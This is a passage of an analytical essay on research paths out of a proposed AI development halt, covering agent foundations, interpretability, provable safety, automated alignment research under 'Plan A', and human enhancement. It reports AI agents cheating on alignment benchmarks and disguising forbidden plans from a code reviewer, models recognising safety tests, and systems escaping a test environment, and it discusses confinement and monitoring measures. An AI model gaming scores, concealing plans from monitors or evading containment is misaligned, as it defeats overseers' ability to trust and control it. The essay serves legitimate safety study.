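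This is a theorem about ideal reasoning, but its guarantee concerns the long run. A trader may still make a finite profit, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong about a particular claim for a long time, and the first critical try would be a single case. Both papers also describe agents with explicit goals or beliefs, but nobody knows how to find a trained network's goals in the numbers that make it up. To apply either theory, researchers would have to show that a network behaves like one of these agents, or else build AI on other foundations.

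MIRI attempted new foundations in 2017. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares hoped to find a practical way to make alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. At the end of 2019 MIRI still described its progress as steady, although the concrete results had disappointed it. A year later Soares admitted that the project had largely failed. He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. The project was abandoned partly because he thought AGI might arrive before such slow work could produce results.

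A halt would remove that last reason, and a large field could spend thirty years on what a small institute tried for about three. Still, the people most committed to this approach lost confidence in it, which is bad news for a halt. MIRI also kept most of the research secret, so outsiders cannot study what went wrong.

The secret project was separate from agent foundations, the older programme behind corrigibility and logical induction. Work on agent foundations continued in 2020, for example on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. The agent foundations team ended in 2024, the year MIRI put policy first. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same person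 thought a failed research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI now works mainly on the halt itself, so somebody else would have to take up the theory.

### Reading trained networks

Interpretability has advanced much faster in recent years. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary published on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes how Anthropic's researchers had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of poetry inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. At each layer of processing, a language model's working state is a long list of numbers. The lens measures how a small change in that state would alter the words the model later produces, averaged over a thousand texts. Researchers can use that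 average to turn any state into a ranked list of the words it inclines the model to say. When they asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

These unspoken words seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations the lens finds, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety tests the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" even on prompts where the model's behaviour looked ordinary.

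This is the most encouraging result so far that bears on the argument about the first critical try. If researchers can see that a system is behaving well because it has noticed the test, they have evidence they could not get from its behaviour alone.

The work also includes a successful prediction. If a model reasons with the things it might say, training it in what to say when interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts it. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in tasks where nobody stopped it, although they had not trained it to behave better in those tasks. Soares wanted a science that could make predictions like this, but about much larger changes in a system.

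The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, roughly a word or part of a word. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. Readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and nobody can interpret some of the later ones. Well-practised computations bypass the representations that the lens reads, so deception that training had made automatic might bypass them too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these representations would be enough.

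Decades would probably help interpretability more than the other approaches, because a cap on training would stop new models from outgrowing the tools. Researchers could spend years on networks that now become obsolete within months. But the paper leaves open how the structure it describes changes with a model's size, and under the cap nobody could legally train much larger models to find out. Even if researchers completely understood the networks of 2026, they would need a theory to extend that understanding to a superintelligence.

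### Proving that a system is safe

A proof could in principle replace trials that nobody can run safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and others, describes a family of schemes with three parts. A *world model* describes how an AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. A *safety specification* states a property the system must have. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme.

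A proof of safety depends on the world model and specification behind it. For software that controls an insulin pump, the world model describes how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification requires blood sugar never to fall below a safe level, and the verifier checks every sequence of doses the software could give. If the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the patient can still collapse on a run even though the proof is flawless. If the specification doesn't mention high blood sugar, software that never gives any insulin may satisfy it.

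The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification inside the model. To conclude that people are safe, someone must also show that the model allows for everything the real world might do, and that any system meeting the specification would be safe. These are claims about the world and about what people value, so they need a different kind of evidence and judgement. Doubt about them limits how much assurance the proof can give. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of a violation at no more than one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. Then the lowest upper bound anyone can claim for the risk is about 5%.

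Dalrymple and others ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs by allowing for too much. It need not describe the whole world, so the scheme could suit an insulin pump or a power grid. The proof also has the advantage of not depending on who or what wrote the software. For a superintelligence, however, the relevant effects include whatever it might think of doing. Soares and colleagues give a small example of this difficulty from 2002, when two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A proof based on a circuit model that left out radio waves would have missed this.

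A computer could learn the world model from data, but this would not remove the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys work on learned models and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use, since errors in perception, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents would learn from experience and that people could also analyse formally. It cites early results, such as ways of measuring how much accuracy a simplified model loses, but presents the full proposal as a vision. With decades of work, formal proof could plausibly make many narrow systems much safer. Even then, claims about the real world could not be proved as theorems, and for a superintelligence those claims are the hard part.

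### Would the halt ban the research needed to end it?

Researchers would have to continue each of these approaches during the halt, so Soares's worry that AI would become more capable before anyone could control it also applies here. According to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page of the book's online supplement, MIRI expects a partial understanding of language models to yield much more efficient AI long before anyone can align it. A government that encouraged interpretability could therefore make its own cap on training ineffective sooner.

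The Jacobian lens shows how closely the two kinds of progress can overlap. Gurnee and colleagues note that their training technique resembles earlier work, in which training on written-out reasoning changed how a model computed even after the written reasoning was removed. They used the idea to instil ethical principles, while others had used it to teach strategies for solving tasks. A tool that shows which representations a model needs for complex reasoning would also interest anyone trying to strengthen that reasoning.

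Article VIII of the draft agreement, which contains the research ban, has no exemption for alignment or interpretability. Applying its wording, along with the training rules, to the kinds of research discussed here gives roughly this result:

| Research | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of idealised agents | Legal, unless it points to a new way of building general AI | The ban extends to paradigms other than machine learning |
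| Reading the internal states of existing models | Legal | It involves running models, which the agreement allows |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Legal | The agency may exempt safety evaluations even from the training limits |
| New training methods meant to make models safer | Legal in small runs if they do not raise capabilities much; in monitored runs only if on the whitelist | The whitelist applies from 10²² FLOP |
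| Hand-written programs that match trained networks | Probably illegal | They could greatly reduce the computation that AI needs |
| Proofs about medical devices or other narrow systems | Legal | The agreement encourages work on specific applications |
| General world models for use in proofs | Unclear | A good one might itself be a general-purpose AI system |

The ban would thus allow most current interpretability research but prohibit some of the research that matters most for ending the halt. The hand-written programs that Soares wants as evidence of understanding would very likely need far less computation than the networks they matched, so writing them might be illegal. MIRI's 2017 project would also have been at risk, because it sought new foundations for AI and the notes to Article VIII leave open the option of restricting other paradigms if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

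Under the agreement, the agency could still allow promising alignment research by classifying it as restricted work that may proceed under supervision. Each country would also need a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, such as an interpretability researcher finding a much more efficient design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, several of which would apply to alignment laboratories. For example, inspectors could review research plans in advance and papers before publication, screen code with AI, and post full-time auditors on site.

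These controls would slow the work and keep much of it from other scientists, as happened with MIRI's secret project. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the agency could also immediately change which research is restricted, and the change would last thirty days before the council had to approve it. Few people would plan a ten-year research programme under rules that could change this way.

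MIRI has not settled where to draw the line between banned and permitted research. After the draft appeared, a reader asked for a workable definition of the banned research, and one of the drafters replied that they had no good answers about the details of Article VIII. Scher's later paper treats the choice of what to restrict as "out of scope". The reader had suggested, among other ideas, banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a new field. Such a rule might separate a cancer detector from a general-purpose model, but it would be much less helpful for alignment, because a theory that worked in only one field could not justify building a superintelligence.

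Safety research that also advances capabilities may do less damage during a halt than it does now. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers must test them on many chips, which makes the work easier to detect. A law-abiding laboratory that learned something useful about efficiency could not use it to train a bigger model. The main danger would be leaks to a secret project, which is an argument for good security and for sharing the riskiest results with few people.

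A halt can also be too strict, since waiting gains nothing if alignment research stalls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to protect that research. It models two rival countries that agree to a pause, and finds that cooperation can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains. In one example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if the two countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact durations mean little, but the example suggests that joint safety research could help an agreement last.

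Governments would have plenty of people to hire for alignment research. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for supporting researchers whom the ban left without work. If a tenth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies moved to alignment, that would be 500 people. They would know today's systems better than almost anyone, but they would also be best able to turn a partial insight into a more efficient AI.

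## Could AI systems do the alignment research instead?

Many people who take the danger seriously agree with MIRI that human researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, but they would have AI systems do most of the work. Those systems would be only somewhat more capable than today's, so people could still control them. Each would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would then help with the next. People would only have to align each system well enough to trust its help with the one after it, without knowing in advance how to align a superintelligence.

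Having AI systems do alignment research is appealing because their labour is cheap. Once one system can do the work of a good alignment researcher, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. AI systems already speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and Anthropic argues that automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety is to keep pace.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023 under the name Superalignment. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, OpenAI planned to build an AI slightly better than people at scientific research and have it work out how to align later systems. OpenAI allowed four years for the project, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left.

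Other developers and researchers still hold versions of the plan. Anthropic writes that it might want its model Claude to align stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems nobody can fully trust, has described what an imaginary company called Magma should do. Redwood argues that until AI more than triples the pace of Magma's software research, the company should scale up its models aggressively and spend most of its safety budget on preparation, including getting ready to extract safety research from AI.

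### Plan A

Companies racing one another would have little time to do any of this carefully. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors that combines automated alignment research with a slowdown. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen and his co-authors believe that people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

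Kokotajlo explained the proposed deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. It rests on four principles:

- *Buy time*: governments ban the rapid progress that would come from letting AI systems automate AI research at full speed.
- *Open the research*: developers publish what happens in their training data centres, including designs and alignment methods, while customers' use of AI stays private.
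- *Spread the technology*: several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- *Keep progress reversible*: if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing it.

The second principle conflicts with MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban publishing much better algorithms. In a discussion of the scenario, a critic argued for tight restrictions on sharing such research. Someone from the AI Futures Project's side replied that these restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress in other ways.

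The slowdown then leads to automated alignment research in stages, which Kokotajlo and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describe in similar terms:

1. In the mid-2030s, developers stop at systems that match the best human experts in almost every profession.
2. They confine these systems to guarded data centres. Connections to the outside are so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour.
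3. They use interpretability and redesigned training to make the systems honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee that this holds in every situation.
4. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, much faster than people could.
5. If all goes well, the systems design a new kind of AI that people can understand, or about which they can prove things.

The slowdown ends with a handover, perhaps around 2040, when people are very certain that the systems are aligned. Governments then give the systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and other human rulers continue to make ordinary policy. In the story, the systems start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they thought it necessary. If nobody has solved alignment, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

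The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement of about a decade, partly because it doesn't expect one between rivals to last much longer. It also estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only people did the research, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

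The number of AI researchers matters less than it seems to. Suppose that alignment would take people thirty years, that they must keep a share *h* of the work for themselves, and that AI systems do the rest *s* times faster. The research then takes

30 × [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*] years.

If *s* is 100 and people can delegate everything, the research takes under four months. If they must do a tenth of it themselves, perhaps to judge which results they can trust, it takes a little over three years. If they must do a third, it takes ten years, and making the AI systems a million times faster would save only a couple of months. So whether Plan A's decade is long enough depends mainly on how much of the work people must do themselves.

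Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, which is higher than the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He defends Plan A as the least bad plan he knows of.

### MIRI's objection

MIRI rejects the idea of having AI systems solve alignment, with or without a slowdown. Its objection builds on premises that it also uses to argue for the halt:

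1. Solving alignment would take original scientific work over a long period, and MIRI thinks any system capable of that would pursue goals persistently.
2. Its research would teach it how developers train, test and monitor AI systems, and where those methods fail. If it had the wrong goals, it would have both the knowledge and a reason to mislead its overseers. Developers would have to align it before they could trust its work, which is the problem they wanted it to solve.
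3. Developers have no ground truth to train it on. A Go program learns from who won the game, and a coding model learns from tests that its programs pass or fail. No comparable score exists for whether a method would align a superintelligence. Developers could reward proposals that human experts find convincing, but that would train the system to convince experts.
4. People could not check the result. By the alchemist argument, they cannot reliably tell a real solution from a persuasive one, and the only complete test would be the first critical try.

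Yudkowsky made the last point in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that no work from a powerful AI would be both simple enough for people to check and sufficient to save the world.

Plan A would manage the danger through control, meaning precautions that should hold even if the AI systems are hostile. A system that would be dangerous if free might still do useful work in confinement. Its overseers could read its written reasoning, search visitors for storage devices, and pay teams to look for ways out. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any system able to help must be too dangerous to use. But the precautions would have to work for about ten years against systems as good as the best human hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep weaker systems inside a test environment, though it had not built that environment to Plan A's standard.

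Control does much less to address the lack of ground truth. A confined system can still hand over a flawed alignment method, and people will spread the flaw themselves when they use the method to build the system's successor. Having other AI systems check the work would help if their errors were independent. In that case, if three reviewers each miss a particular flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they learned from the same data and share a blind spot, all three could miss it nearly 20% of the time. Under Plan A, reviewers would be trained independently, but their mistakes may still be hard to keep independent if companies train their systems on much the same text and publish their methods to one another as the plan requires.

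Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He thinks intelligent systems might realise that they are misaligned and hide it until they no longer need to, so developers cannot rely on testing to find every fault. He still thinks alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A well, but he does not expect anyone to solve it in time. He disagrees with MIRI about whether AI systems could be trusted to do alignment research before somebody has solved most of the problem.

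### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Several studies in 2026 tested parts of the plan on existing systems. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and other faults in language models with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an experiment in which Claude looked for better ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

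The largest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, power seeking and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about thirty minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could read the result before trying again.

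Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 would have closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third gives an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 43%. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

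The agents reduced all ten faults, closing 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. A method that merely exploited the original benchmarks would probably have failed some of these checks.

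Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

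The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so would be raised by luck alone. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for people. But the human figure is an average of six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

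Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker system could align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to what the companies hope to do. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the result does not show what would happen with a much more capable successor.

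The monitors found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten had written training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation itself.

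### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. These were the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. An agent running on Opus 4.8 received each question, $3,000 in credit for running the model, computing power for experiments, and six days. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

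The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their weakness was judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

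Each agent could ask another AI system to review its draft, and the results bear directly on whether AI systems could check alignment research. Over about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the work. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor research or would have rejected anything. However, the agents did not misrepresent their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

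Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them, so the result may not hold for long.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its claim about the intern is consistent with both of the August studies, since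 a well-defined task requires little judgment from the agent.

The main agents in those two studies ran on the same model, Opus 4.8. It did well when it could use a score to check within an hour whether it was getting closer, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The studies also differed in subject, cost and number of attempts, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference in performance. But the difference is what one would expect if MIRI's objection is right.

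### Does success on measurable failures count against MIRI?

MIRI fears that a system will behave well only until it could take over, and no benchmark measures that failure. The August study left such problems out on purpose. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks so that an objective score, rather than a fallible person, would decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that on such tasks, human misjudgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. Another version of the August study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

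Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would therefore have expected the agents to succeed about as much as a sceptic would, so their success is weak evidence either way. It does count against the cruder view that AI systems cannot contribute to alignment research until they are too dangerous to use, because the agents did useful work under supervision and their cheating was mostly minor.

The study also gives a reason for caution about failures that nobody can measure. When agents worked against a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. The methods generalised only when the agents had several benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways. If fixes need that much varied measurement to generalise, there is little reason to expect them to work on a fault that has no measurements.

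Automation might even widen the gap between the problems developers can fix and those they cannot. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which makes experiments slow. They expect feedback on capability to remain easier to get, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. MIRI's warning about training away the visible signs of misbehaviour also becomes more pressing if agents can remove those signs in a weekend, because governments and developers would lose the incidents that might persuade them to stop.

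Better experiments could test the disputed part of the plan. Organisers could train a model with a hidden fault that appears only in conditions the automated researchers cannot reproduce, ask those researchers to find and remove it, and then check the model in those conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest a related experiment, training a system to use the current generation of models to predict new faults in the next. A long record of correct predictions would be the kind of evidence Soares asks human scientists for. Neither experiment would show how a superintelligence would behave, but failure at both would be a strong reason not to rely on Plan A's AI researchers.

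A halt would not stop people from running such experiments or from using existing AI systems such as Opus 4.8 to help. Half an hour of training on one chip takes about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP at the speed MIRI's draft agreement assumes, roughly one five-thousandth of the level at which developers would have to report a run. The agreement would forbid training the far more capable automated researchers on which Plan A depends, and the results with Opus 4.8 suggest that open-ended research needs something better than current models. The AI Futures Project's own scenario includes a longer shutdown, Plan S, under which existing systems keep running but nobody may create new ones. Replying to the critic who wanted tighter restrictions, the project's side called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

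## Why does MIRI look to smarter humans?

Like those who plan to use AI for alignment research, MIRI thinks people at their present level of ability should probably hand alignment to somebody smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI observes that AI researchers who feel a problem is beyond them naturally turn to AI. MIRI would rather produce more capable researchers by raising human intelligence.

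MIRI's argument starts from the alchemists, who could not tell a real method from a convincing one. MIRI thinks it is possible in principle to tell them apart, because believing one can make gold and knowing how to knock neutrons off lead atoms are different states of knowledge. Modern scientists have the same trouble. They cling to pet theories until experiments refute them several times, and some never give them up. This usually does limited harm, but it could be fatal on the first critical try with superintelligence.

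MIRI thinks smarter people might not have this weakness. Its example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight hints in the data, long before satellite clocks made the effect obvious. MIRI suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". Elsewhere in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI says such a person would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and under budget unless it would.

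MIRI also argues that humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and a modestly enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions. Nobody would have to instil decent goals from nothing, as developers must with AI. Enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to design a superintelligence whose goals made control unnecessary, without having to match or control it themselves.

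### From a last resort to the way out of a halt

Yudkowsky described the idea more bleakly in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in April 2023. They recorded it the day after TIME ran Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and he doubted there was time to raise genetically engineered children. He hoped instead that researchers could compare people's genomes with their achievements in life, work out which proteins mattered, and find something to give adults.

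That hope was why Yudkowsky, in TIME, had considered an exception for AI trained only on biology. Biology had the advantage that a laboratory can test an AI's prediction of how a protein folds, whereas nobody can safely test whether an alignment method it proposes will work on a superintelligence. Even so, he told Patel that a very smart AI that understood biology would probably kill everyone. He called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass", after the desperate long throw late in an American football game. His other desperate ideas included using brain scanners to teach people to notice their own rationalising, and releasing a billion sensible chatbots on Twitter.

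MIRI has since explained why even the biology exception is risky. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* imagines a weak AI that extracts medical facts from research papers and translates them into a special-purpose language. Developers would train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learns as little as possible about people, programming or itself, and they would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI still calls this extremely dangerous, because an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general. It would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and would prefer not to try. The book's supplement says carefully targeted AI might speed up work on enhancement, but the note gives reason to expect little help from AI beyond what already exists.

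In January 2025, Yudkowsky discussed human enhancement again on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, in an episode titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. He argued largely from people's cognitive limits and their poor record of getting new kinds of project right on the first attempt. In an earlier online discussion, he had described his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and solve the problem with a clever theory.

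By September 2025, when the book came out, MIRI was presenting enhancement as the way out of a halt and the best plan it could think of that might work. The science had changed little since 2023, but MIRI was now assuming more time. In 2023 Yudkowsky was looking for something that might work before AI companies built a superintelligence. A halt of several decades would leave time for methods he had then considered too slow.

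### The limits MIRI puts on the claim

MIRI says it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice. It has no expertise in the biology and relies on researchers who told it that some near-term approaches look promising. It is more confident that the option deserves much more investment than it gets. It describes enhancement as the most promising at present of several routes that do not depend on AI.

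In MIRI's view, enhancement could not replace the halt. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced people racing AI to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, racing the Model T. Making people smarter than Einstein would not save anyone in 2028 or 2032. Many enhanced researchers might still need years or decades to solve alignment, and they could not do it in six years while companies raced ahead.

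People who dislike human enhancement can still support the halt. MIRI suggests postponing the argument over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. This is politically sensible, because many people who want to stop AI development would object to altering human beings. But anyone who supports the halt and rejects enhancement needs another way for the halt to end, and MIRI says less about the alternatives.

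### Does higher intelligence bring better judgement?

Chris Dawson of the University of Bath found some evidence that people with higher IQs make more accurate predictions. His study, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better*, used a nationally representative sample of 3,946 people in England aged over 50. They estimated their own chances of survival, and Dawson compared their answers with forecasts from national life tables. He measured IQ by combining scores on memory tests, number puzzles, word recall and other tasks, according to PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*. NDTV's *Shocking link found between low IQ and bad life choices* reports that people in the lowest 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as those in the top 2.5%.

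Dawson also used genetic variants linked to IQ. People inherit these variants largely by chance, so a pattern that follows them is less likely to come from schooling or wealth. The result held, and Dawson said that low cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased estimates (University of Bath, *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*). In an earlier study, *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023), people with the highest cognitive test scores were 22% more likely than those with the lowest to be realistic about their finances.

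These findings support the direction of MIRI's claim but fall far short of establishing its conclusion. Lifespan is a familiar subject with published statistics, whereas alignment researchers would be judging something nobody had built. The measure is also imperfect, because it counts people as mistaken even if they have good reason to expect a longer life than the national tables imply.

The effect may also be too small for MIRI's purposes. The top and bottom 2.5% of people average about 70 IQ points apart. Suppose errors halve over those 70 points and the same proportional trend continues beyond them. Another 30 points would then cut errors by about a quarter. In the earlier example of 1,000 alignment proposals, judges approved nine that worked and 99 that did not. Cutting the wrong approvals by a quarter would leave about 74, so an approved proposal would have an 11% chance of working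 instead of 8%. Raising the chance to 90% would mean cutting the wrong approvals to one. These figures are only illustrative, because forecasts of one's own death are a poor guide to judgements about alignment. But they suggest that MIRI needs something like a threshold beyond which people stop fooling themselves. There is no sign of one in Dawson's data, though only about a hundred people in his sample were in the top 2.5%.

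MIRI's own example, Einstein, both supports and weakens its case. He found general relativity by thinking hard about slight clues, which shows what a great mind can do with little evidence. But he then spent about three decades on a unified theory of physics, expecting a success that never came. Psychologists also distinguish the ability to think a problem through from the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view, and a person can have much more of one than the other.

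*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by a supporter who works on human intelligence amplification, argues that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but that this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Few people jump off a roof because they sincerely believe they can fly. A needle that has just been in an HIV-positive person frightens anyone who understands how viruses spread, though the virus is invisible. Smarter AI developers might find the dangers of a superintelligence just as vivid, and stop trying to build one.

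A reader of the essay's sequel concluded the opposite, that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Several million people alive now have IQs above 145, and almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even though it is no longer an obscure subject. This observation is awkward for MIRI. If most of these people have considered the danger and dismissed it, anyone who trusts the judgement of very able people has a reason to doubt MIRI's case. If they are wrong to dismiss it, great ability protects people from error less than MIRI hopes. MIRI could reply that most of them have never looked closely, which is plausible, and that people well above 145 would do better. The essay's writer had no settled answer on how good people's strategic judgement would be after enhancement, but guessed that enhancement would still prove very valuable.

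Overconfidence may also have easier remedies than enhancement. A listener who largely agreed with Yudkowsky's January 2025 diagnosis asked whether better organisations and habits could correct it without any change to people's brains. Researchers could start testing this now by giving the planted flaws described earlier to able people whose measured intelligence differs widely, and recording how sure each person is of each answer. MIRI's case would be stronger if the most able were rarely both sure and wrong. If they solved more problems but were just as overconfident about the rest, enhancement would not remove the bottleneck.

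### Would enhanced people keep human motives?

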